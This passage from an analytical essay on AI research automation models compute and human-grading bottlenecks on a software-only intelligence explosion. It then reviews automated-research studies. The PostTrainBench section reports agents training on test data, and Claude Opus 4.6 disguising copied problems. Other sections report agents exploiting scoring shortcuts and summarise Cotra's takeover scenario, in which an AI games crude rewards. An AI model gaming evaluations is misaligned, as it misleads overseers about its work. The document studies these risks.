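where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to staff and companies respond by using about 20% more of it per employee, σ is about 2.

In the first version of the analysis, K was the computing used for research, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing. In the second version, K was the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research computing divided by the computing used for training. This assumes that an experiment has to be close in size to the models it is meant to improve, so each experiment needs more computing as models grow. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra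 experiments.

The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. This suggests they were substituting computing for labor if they were buying more of an input that had become cheap, but not if they were paying more for an input they couldn't do without.

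Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Data | σ, research computing | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar. But 0.89 is below 1, and with a standard error of 0.10 the true value could easily be 1, so the evidence for substitution depends partly on how they calculated the price of computing.

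The data are also thin, with fewer than 30 observations. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest figure is research computing, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate has a problem too, because adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed σ completely, which shouldn't have happened if research computing were the right measure.

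Their theoretical result is clearer. They use F for research effort, so progress depends on F^λ, and with hardware fixed an explosion requires

- λ > β if σ is above 1, which is the familiar condition r > 1
- (1 − s)λ > β if σ is exactly 1
- β < 0 if σ is below 1.

With equal weights, the middle condition requires λ to be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, an explosion can occur only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a constant staff of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

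### Can experiments get cheaper?

Davidson's best reply is that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the formula, software multiplies both inputs, so K becomes AK and L becomes AL. Research effort then grows in proportion to A whatever the value of σ, which removes the ceiling and makes the condition for an explosion r > 1 again. If the number of experiments the same machines could run grew only in proportion to A^0.5, while AI labour still grew in proportion to A, experiments would eventually limit research effort when σ is below 1, and r would have to exceed 2.

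Sceptics can answer that if a company uses better software to train more capable models, rather than to match its old ones with less compute, it will need to test ideas on more capable models too. Each test will then take up as much of its hardware as before.

Davidson objects that if near-frontier experiments were a true bottleneck, progress in algorithms should already have slowed. Over the past decade, the computing used in the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply, so fewer of these experiments were possible, but he says progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against a σ of zero for frontier experiments, because at that value hiring many more researchers, as companies did in the same period, wouldn't have helped. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed hardware, because the growing training runs may have produced some of the measured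 progress.

He also expects automated researchers to learn more from small experiments. Today the results of small experiments are often misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Automated researchers might become better at predicting which ones will fail, though they would probably need some large experiments to learn this. A company could also stop trying to build more capable models for a while and work on reaching the same ability with less compute. It could then run more experiments, and later use the compute it saved to train a more capable model.

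Davidson also replies that economists typically estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas full automation could change it by many factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms redesign production around whatever is abundant. AI researchers might make similar changes in days or weeks.

The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times, which is already above the 5.7 ceiling for ρ = −0.4. Eight guesses are not strong evidence, but they suggest the manufacturing figure is too pessimistic for AI.

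Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases this judgement on conversations with researchers and on the many ways abundant labour could save computing, but accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower ceiling. He also argues that the choice of value within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, because in the table above a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if it is −0.2. With millions of AI researchers, a leading developer might reach a thousandfold increase as soon as it automated the work.

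His last argument is that AI can improve in several ways, and a shortage of compute would have to limit all of them to prevent an explosion. A company might get large gains from better training data or from scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Some of these methods need few large experiments, although better data may require human graders.

At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. In this model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The model rules out a software-only singularity by assumption, and the paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable.

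Davidson defines an explosion as software gains worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, and puts the chance of one despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. Epoch AI puts the chance of a gain that large at about 15%. A fast takeoff would need gains worth only about a thousandfold increase.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Limited compute could also slow software progress by restricting model size. Some algorithms help large models far more than small ones. If past gains came mostly from such algorithms, those gains required ever larger training runs as well as clever researchers.

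In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the innovations they tested made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before today's Transformers. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations the team hadn't tested still gave a total gain of less than a hundredfold.

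They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the computing to reach a modest standard, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023, they attributed the total gain to these sources:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
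| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in doublings. If a company had adopted both and then bought more computers without discovering anything new, its efficiency would have kept rising relative to an LSTM, but it would have made no software progress relative to its own earlier Transformers.

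Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much slower progress would have been without larger training runs. For models trained with 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, compared with about every seven months when training runs grew. For the same research effort, the slower rate would cut r almost in half, lowering the central estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 1, the threshold for an explosion. But Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes a similar cut, so halving it would count much of the same effect twice.

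The correction could be too small, because even the 13-month figure comes mostly from the switch to Transformers, without which progress would have been far slower. It could also be too large, because a software-only singularity would start from today's hardware, which can train models using many millions of times more than 10¹⁸ operations, and researchers may not yet have found most of the algorithms that work at this scale. Forethought therefore thinks that scale dependence could count either for or against an explosion.

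Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate a long way, from models with at most about 29 million weights to 2023 training runs more than 10,000 times larger than their experiments. They didn't run experiments on training data or cover the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks that better data explains much of recent progress, and it is unclear how much those gains depend on scale. Epoch AI also guesses that software now improves about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, while many estimates of r assume threefold. The higher figure roughly doubles the growth rate, which would cancel out the halving of r. Even so, Epoch AI concludes that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely than it had thought.

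DeepSeek's work shows why the two effects are hard to separate. The company built a strong model with limited hardware, which suggests that good ideas can make up for a shortage of compute. But DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*

### Experiments that could settle it

Since r may be close to 1, even a moderate compute bottleneck could determine whether an explosion occurs. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found that the conditions for an explosion held in 49% of simulations, but warns against treating the 49% as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and including those limits could only make an explosion harder.

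Past spending can't settle the value of σ, because it doesn't show what companies would have achieved with a different mix of labour and computing. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to estimate it. Trammell's proposed test with larger and larger groups of AI agents could also help estimate σ, if every group had the same computing budget and the group sizes varied widely. With ten times the labour, the formula predicts that progress will be 3.2, 2.8 or 2.4 times as fast for the three values of ρ in the first table, and noisy results could easily hide the difference. With a thousand times the labour, the predictions are 32, 10 and 4.9 times as fast.

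The trial should also test the winning ideas on much larger models. If small experiments reliably predict which changes work at a thousand times the scale, the argument that experiments must grow with frontier models becomes much weaker. If the predictions are often wrong, extra AI researchers will soon have to wait for compute to run larger experiments.

To test scale dependence separately, researchers could repeat the comparison of old and new algorithms with much larger models, and include training data and reinforcement learning. They would mainly need to measure how quickly new discoveries improve models when the size of the training run stays fixed at a recent level. If that rate is less than about half the usual estimate of software progress, an r of 1.9 would fall below 1, and automated research on fixed hardware would slow down even without human involvement.

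## What a human grading step does to the feedback loop

The models of software progress described so far leave out the people who grade AI work. This section adds them to show how much a grading step could slow the loop, and when it would stop progress from accelerating. The calculations are illustrations that use published equations and estimates of research returns, but the grading values are invented unless a source is named.

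### Work that stays at human pace

Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days, and people spend five of them judging results. If AI systems did everything else instantly, the project would still take five days, so it would be 20 times as fast. More generally, if a share h of the work stays at human pace and the rest becomes m times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / [h + (1 − h)/m]

However large m becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/h. Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law.

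| Share at human pace | Rest is 10 times as fast | Rest is 100 times as fast | Rest is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

These caps still allow a fast takeoff. Three years of progress would take less than eight weeks at 20 times the present pace, and a little over seven months at five times. Grading would have to make up at least a third of the work to stop three years of progress from fitting into one year.

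The cap also assumes that other work can't make up for scarce grading at all. In practice, a research team might run ten times as many experiments before asking a person to judge anything, and learn more from each judgement. Tadepalli derives a more general cap for research in which people do a share h of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited:

maximum research effort = h^(−1/(1−σ))

Effort here is measured relative to research done entirely by people, who can all move to the tasks that still need them. If σ is 0, the cap is 1/h, which is 20 when h is 5% and 5 when h is 20%. With σ at 0.61, his central value, those caps rise to about 2,200 and about 62. But that value comes from a general model of AI automation, so it is weak evidence of how well other research work can substitute for grading.

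The human share may also shrink. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that still requires people. If this applied to grading, a 20% share would fall to 8% after one doubling and 3.2% after two, raising the simple cap from 5 to about 31. However, his estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder to automate, and grading might be hard to automate for a different reason, such as the lack of a reliable way to check the grader.

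### When each grade goes further

So far, an hour of grading contributes the same amount however good the software is. Label efficiency changes that. Suppose people supply H hours of grading a year, and better software learns more from each hour, so that

effective grading = H A^η

If η is 1, doubling the software level doubles what each hour contributes. If η is 0.5, each hour contributes about 1.4 times as much, and if η is 0, it contributes the same as before.

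In the feedback loop, research effort now combines AI labour with effective grading, using the same constant-elasticity formula as for experiment compute. On fixed hardware, AI labour grows in proportion to A. If η is below 1, effective grading grows more slowly, and if σ is also below 1, it eventually holds back the whole process. Research effort then grows only in proportion to A^η, which gives

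(1/A) dA/dt = c A^(ηλ − β)

Progress accelerates only if ηλ is larger than β, which means η must exceed 1/r. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the threshold is about 0.72. Each doubling of the software level would have to make an hour of grading at least 65% more productive. The threshold rises to 0.83 if r is 1.2 and falls to 0.53 if r is 1.9. If η reaches 1, grading keeps up with AI labour and the condition is r > 1 again.

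With η at 0, the growth rate falls as software improves, so acceleration can't last. Whitfill and Wu derived the same result for a fixed supply of experiments. But automation could still cause a large jump in speed before the slowdown. Suppose software progress starts at ten times today's speed, and grading is the scarce input from then on. The table shows how long software would take to improve a thousandfold if it now doubles every 4.5 months. Both columns have an r of about 1.39, but the second uses Forethought's lower value for λ.

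| Label efficiency (η) | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 years | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 16 months | 7 months |
| 0.72 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1 | 1.6 months | 2.6 months |

Forethought counts a thousandfold gain as roughly three years of recent AI progress. With η at 0.5, the loop slows down in both columns, but in the second it still produces a thousandfold gain in seven months. A fast takeoff therefore doesn't require η to be above the threshold. At η = 0, the times in the two columns differ by more than 50 years, because β determines how much harder each further improvement becomes.

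Grading may also take some time to become scarce. If η is 0.5, a thousandfold improvement in software raises the ratio of AI labour to effective grading only about 32-fold.

The conditions are easier to meet if AI labour can replace grading more readily. If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates when

r [1 − s(1 − η)] > 1

where s is the weight of grading in research effort. With r at 1.39 and a weight of one half, η has to exceed only about 0.44. If the weight is below about 0.28, progress accelerates even if η is 0. If σ is above 1, enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of grading, and r > 1 is sufficient whatever the value of η. An AI system might, for example, write a test that settles a question people used to judge, or narrow 50 candidate answers down to two before a person compares them.

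A company can also hire more graders. If grading hours grow at a steady rate n, and η is below 1/r, the growth rate of software settles at

n r / (1 − ηr)

Suppose grading hours double every four months, as Mercor's revenue recently did. With r at 1.39, software would eventually double every 2.9 months if η is 0, compared with 4.5 months today, and about every 27 days if η is 0.5. Modest gains in label efficiency therefore make hiring much more effective. Grading hours couldn't keep doubling every four months for many years, but a fast takeoff would need that pace for only a few months.

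### How fast is label efficiency rising?

The best available evidence on η is indirect. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways to get more from each human comparison when training a language model with nine billion weights. In the standard method, they collected all the comparisons from the original model before training began. In the best new method, they updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons.

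The new method also chose which answers to compare. The language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer in each pair a person would prefer. The program then requested a judgement on the pair where the predictions varied most. If the networks all predict that the same answer will win, a person's choice probably won't improve them much. For a question about a comment's tone, asking someone to choose between "positive" and "neutral" is more useful than asking them to choose between "positive" and "positive sentiment".

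With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the results the standard method achieved with 200,000. Earlier research had reported gains of two to five times. Extrapolating from their curves, Asghari and colleagues expect a million comparisons with the new method to match a billion with the standard one, a thousandfold gain.

One way to estimate η is to treat the standard method as typical of 2022 and the new one as typical of 2026. If software doubled every 4.5 months in between, it improved about 1,600-fold. The measured tenfold gain in label efficiency over that period would then give an η of about 0.31, well below the threshold of 0.72, while the extrapolated thousandfold gain would give 0.93, well above it.

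Neither figure is a proper estimate of η. Both methods started from the same pretrained model, so the comparison leaves out anything that better pretraining adds to the value of a grade. But some developers were already retraining on fresh comparisons by 2022, so using the standard method as the baseline overstates the improvement since then. The thousandfold figure may also reflect the old method's limits more than the new method's gains, because a method that has almost stopped improving needs an enormous number of extra comparisons to match even a slightly better result.

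A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, made the choices in this experiment, so again no people made them. The results show that a program can learn a fixed set of preferences from fewer comparisons, but not that people could give useful grades on harder work.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) also reports better results from the same amount of feedback, by steering the model towards answers it has explored less. Together, these results make an η of zero unlikely for ordinary chatbot training. A company could test whether η is high enough for acceleration by giving several generations of models the same number of grading hours on the same kinds of research task and measuring how much each generation improves.

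### Waiting for grades

Even if each grade becomes far more useful, people still need time to give it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord examines how generation time limits growth.

The usual equations treat progress as continuous, so every small improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord instead divides progress into rounds. Round n takes time Tₙ and raises A by a finite amount. He proves that A can grow to infinity by a fixed date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

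- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before that date.
- The gains from the rounds add up to infinity.

If the rounds take 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, infinitely many fit into 24 months, so even a fixed gain per round would make A infinite by then. But if every round takes at least a week, only a finite number fit in before any given date, and A remains finite however much each round adds.

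Larger gains per round can't compensate for rounds that don't shorten fast enough. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes time 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, but A never reaches infinity in finite time. In another, round n takes time 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity in finite time.

A compulsory week of grading would therefore rule out infinite growth in finite time. This matters little for the grading argument, because a fast takeoff doesn't require infinite growth, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects it. If software doubled every week, it would improve a thousandfold in ten weeks and by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion in a year, which is close to the top of Forethought's range for how far software could improve on fixed hardware. In Ord's view, progress could be dangerous without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace stayed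 there, each year would bring a decade of progress.

A long delay could still prevent a fast takeoff if each round improves the software only slightly. To improve it a thousandfold in six months, a company with weekly rounds would have to improve it by about 30% per round. If each round took 13 weeks, about as long as some of today's largest training runs, there would be time for only two, and each would have to improve the software about 32-fold.

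Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could avoid some long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, though they say it is unclear how far this can go. This would shorten each round of improvement, but human grades are used at this stage, so waiting for them could take up a larger share of each round.

A company could also start new experiments while people grade the results of the last ones. This would keep its machines busy, but the grades would arrive too late to influence the experiments already under way. Ord considers a similar case, in which the speed of progress depends on what the software level was a fixed time earlier. He finds that growth can still be faster than exponential, but can't reach infinity in finite time.

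Ord thinks generation times are unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, even without human graders. An AI system might rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if nothing else improved. Better pretraining methods take months to develop. In the path to an explosion that he considers plausible, growth speeds up while generations get shorter, continues at a high but steady percentage rate once they reach their minimum length, and eventually levels off as the software approaches its limits. Slow human grading would lengthen the minimum generation time and lower the steady growth rate.

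Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. If the reports also included the time spent waiting for people, they would show whether faster grading could speed up the loop or whether training and experiments were the main delay.

### More copies of the same researcher

Suppose human graders can train a model to the level of an expert AI researcher but no further. That would limit what one copy can do, but the company could still run more copies, run them faster and reduce the cost of each.

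Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce might be. They treat about 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, which is the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to produce about 10¹³ tokens a day, the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

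This estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's. It also counts all of the computing power OpenAI uses to run its models, although the company needs much of it to serve customers. But even a hundredth of the lowest figure would be 20,000 researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ.

When better software makes a model cheaper to run, the company can check the improvement automatically by comparing the scores and costs of the old and new versions on the same tests. It can also train the cheaper model to reproduce the original's outputs. The original has already learned from human grades, so people don't need to grade those outputs again. The tests could miss a loss of quality in areas they don't cover, but occasional human checks might be enough to catch it.

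Researchers already measure progress this way. Tadepalli's main efficiency estimate is that the computing a model needs to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year, after removing the effect of better hardware. That estimate comes from a small number of open-weight models over a short period, but it didn't require anyone to grade the models' answers individually.

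An efficiency loop could therefore continue without new human grades. AI systems doing research would find ways to run more such systems, which would then look for further efficiency gains. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the systems multiply without necessarily becoming smarter. He also warns that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at tasks where there is no clear way to rate the results.

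Whether an efficiency loop would be enough depends on what the AI researchers can already do. In Tadepalli's model, a software-only singularity needs progress in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing provides on tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing has to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

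Tadepalli calculates a return, similar to r, for both efficiency and capability, and both returns have to exceed 1. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22). Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of his simulations. At the central estimates, human grading could slow capability growth to about a third of its historical rate before capability became the tighter limit.

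That margin is smaller in most of the simulations, where the median return for capability is 2.01. It also wouldn't help if some essential research tasks always needed people. The model assumes the human share keeps shrinking towards zero. If it stopped at 5%, progress would eventually slow down. The division between the two kinds of progress is also inexact. Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as an efficiency gain, but a ceiling on human judgement could limit some of those gains too.

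Whether the efficiency loop can start therefore depends on how high the ceiling is. If human graders can train a model that does every part of AI research adequately, the loop can start, and the company doesn't need better graders to keep it going. If the best model they can train still can't choose which experiments are worth running, more copies will produce more experiments, but people will have to make those choices, and the extra copies may not make up for a lack of talent.

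### A human-graded researcher in many copies

Cotra's 2022 essay, which includes a hypothetical about rewards for business advice, describes how human grading and a fast takeoff could occur together. A fictional company called Magma trains an AI scientist, Alex, with human feedback and some automatic measures, such as game scores. Magma then runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex. The copies work on better chips and AI software, which let Magma run more copies and make each one more capable, and decades of innovation happen in months.

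People keep rewarding Alex, and the company keeps training it on those rewards. But nobody can follow what all the copies are doing, so the rewards come to depend on crude observations, such as whether profits are rising. One judgement about profits can cover the work of a million copies, so the number of judgements doesn't have to grow with the amount of research.

The grades become much less informative as a result. A rise in profits doesn't show which decisions caused it, and Alex can earn rewards by making the results look better than they are. Cotra argues that this process would probably end in an AI takeover if companies raced ahead with only basic precautions. A company could remove the grading bottleneck this way, but it would lose much of its ability to notice when the AI systems do something wrong.

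Cotra thought progress would probably be slower than in this scenario, with more specialised systems and no clear break between training and use. She also assumed, without arguing for it, that training with human feedback can produce a system capable of advancing science on its own. If graders couldn't train a model that far, Magma would have no model like Alex to copy.

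## Whether AI research can be graded without people

A software-only singularity needs AI systems that are good at AI research, even if they are mediocre at everything else. If developers can reward AI research automatically, the difficulty of grading novels and business plans is much less of an obstacle.

Chan and colleagues think AI research is well suited to automation because it happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success. An AI agent can make a change, observe the result and keep the changes that speed up its own progress. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an essay sceptical of forecasts of an intelligence explosion, accepts that some parts of training have simple measures, such as whether a model's prediction errors fall, but argues that those parts don't currently limit progress.

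### Six steps and their measures

Suppose a researcher suspects that deleting repeated documents from the training data would improve a model. She has to decide whether the question is worth asking, design an experiment, write the code, run it, interpret the results and choose what to do next. A program can check some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | Automatic measure | What it can miss |
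|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | None at the time | Whether the answer would matter |
| Designing an experiment | Cost, and whether the result repeats | Whether the comparison tests the idea |
| Writing code | Tests and running time | Faults the tests don't cover |
| Running it | Whether it finishes, and computing used | Very little |
| Interpreting results | Statistical tests and fresh data | Another explanation for the result |
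| Deciding what to pursue | Later results | What the untried options would have achieved |

One score is sometimes enough to grade several steps. If the researcher only wants the lowest error rate on a fixed test, someone still has to choose the test, but nobody has to grade her design or her code, because bad choices in either will raise the error rate.

Current AI abilities roughly follow this pattern. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at choosing goals.

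### When a program keeps the score

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and error. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any new version. Language models propose edits, and the system runs each edited program and stores it with its score. Later prompts include some of the best earlier programs, so the models can build on them.

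Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are idle, so poor assignments waste capacity. A simulator scored each new rule on past workloads. The winning rule also beat Google's existing one on recent workloads that the search hadn't used. After Google introduced it everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

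AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The search used half of a set of realistic inputs, and the team kept the other half for testing. The calculation became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The optimization took days, compared with months of engineering by hand.

These gains held outside the search, but they had only a small effect on the loop. If software doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, a 1% saving equals about two days of progress. However, AlphaEvolve used models from early 2025, and Novikov and colleagues found that it worked better with stronger models.

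People put a lot of work into the scores, though they didn't grade the individual programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical research with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

Anthropic repeats a simpler test for every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic set both the goal and the measure, and warns that the speedup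 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Real training code has far less waste to remove, so the result measures Claude's progress on this kind of task, not how much faster Anthropic can train its models.

### Can agents train a model?

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested AI agents on a larger piece of AI research. Each agent had to improve a small pretrained model's score on a benchmark, with internet access and ten hours on one powerful processor. The agents got no starter code or training data, and they weren't allowed to train on the test questions, change the grading program or submit a different model.

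The researchers chose seven benchmarks. Five have answers that a program can check. An AI judge graded the other two, which cover creative writing and health advice. The table shows average scores for four small models before and after training by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent overall. The last column gives the scores of the versions the models' developers trained.

| Benchmark | Before | After training by agent | Developers' version |
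|---|---|---|---|
| Using software functions | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The pretrained models scored 18.1% without further training when their prompts included a few worked examples, so much of the agent's overall gain may have come from the models learning the expected format.

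The mathematics results also show that a clear score doesn't guarantee progress. A program can easily check answers to competition problems, yet the agents achieved little. One reason was limited time, since developers typically use thousands of processor hours for this kind of training. The agents also relied almost entirely on fine-tuning, and only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning.

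Agents sometimes beat a model's developers on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89% on a test of using software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Rank and colleagues point out that Google was building a general-purpose model, while the agent had only one benchmark to improve. They expect a model trained this way to be less useful for other tasks.

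Some agents also broke the rules. An AI judge checked every run, and a run that failed the check received the untrained model's score. In one set of runs, the judge found 23 apparent violations by five agents. One agent trained on ten copies of all 448 questions in the science test. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most, with violations in 12 of 84 runs. It once tried to disguise copied problems by renaming the functions in them. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on test data for the software-function benchmark, so there is also reason for some caution about its 89%.

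A company that used these scores as rewards would have to check for cheating, but checks such as looking for test questions in a training file don't require judging whether the research was good. An AI system can do much of this checking, though Rank and colleagues say theirs may have missed some violations and flagged some honest runs.

The agents in this test date from March 2026 or earlier. The best score rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% within about six months.

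### An open problem with a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports on agents that worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, an unsolved problem in AI safety. People face a version of this problem when they grade a model that knows more than they do, so a general solution would also make human grades more useful.

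The agents' score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model, the teacher is the weak one, and the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student reaches 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR is 0.75.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which shared findings through a forum, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, several times what two people would work in a normal week. *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $22 per agent-hour, including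 the computing used to train models. That is about a fifth of what Mercor pays its experts.

Outside the original test, the best method worked on both mathematics and programming data, but another method worked only on mathematics. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. Performance improved by half a percentage point, which could have been due to chance. They suspect they didn't extract the model's own judgements well enough, but they also say the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents had worked with.

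The agents found shortcuts too. On the mathematics data, they could often identify the right answer by picking the most common one, without learning anything from the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had already worked hard to make the tests difficult to exploit. They ended up using only the chatbot data for the main search because it was the most resistant to shortcuts.

People also helped by giving each agent a different research direction. Without this guidance, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and progressed more slowly. But when people also prescribed the research steps, the results got worse.

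In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic describes choosing research directions as the only meaningful role left to people in this project, but that understates the work of building a score that the agents couldn't easily exploit. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in this kind of research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

A study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in August 2026, is more encouraging about whether gains last. Agents had to retrain a model to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, without making it less capable. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's safety score and a perfect score each method closed. A method that raised safe behaviour from 60% of tests to 90% would have closed three quarters of the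 gap.

The agents' methods improved the safety scores and preserved the model's abilities. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and did well in a separate audit of behaviour over longer conversations. These checks make it less likely that the agents had only learned to exploit the original benchmarks. But people had chosen which behaviours to reduce and how to measure them.

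### Work that people had to judge

Agents have done worse when their research had no agreed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering in two cases, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that working code and completed experiments don't always produce acceptable research.

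People may also have to help before a task succeeds. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A company that counts only successes could therefore overestimate how much its agents can do alone.

By Anthropic's figures, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. People supervising at a high level could still set the aim and check the result, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of the research took place without human judgement. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, and the figure would be too high if they overrated Claude's independence.

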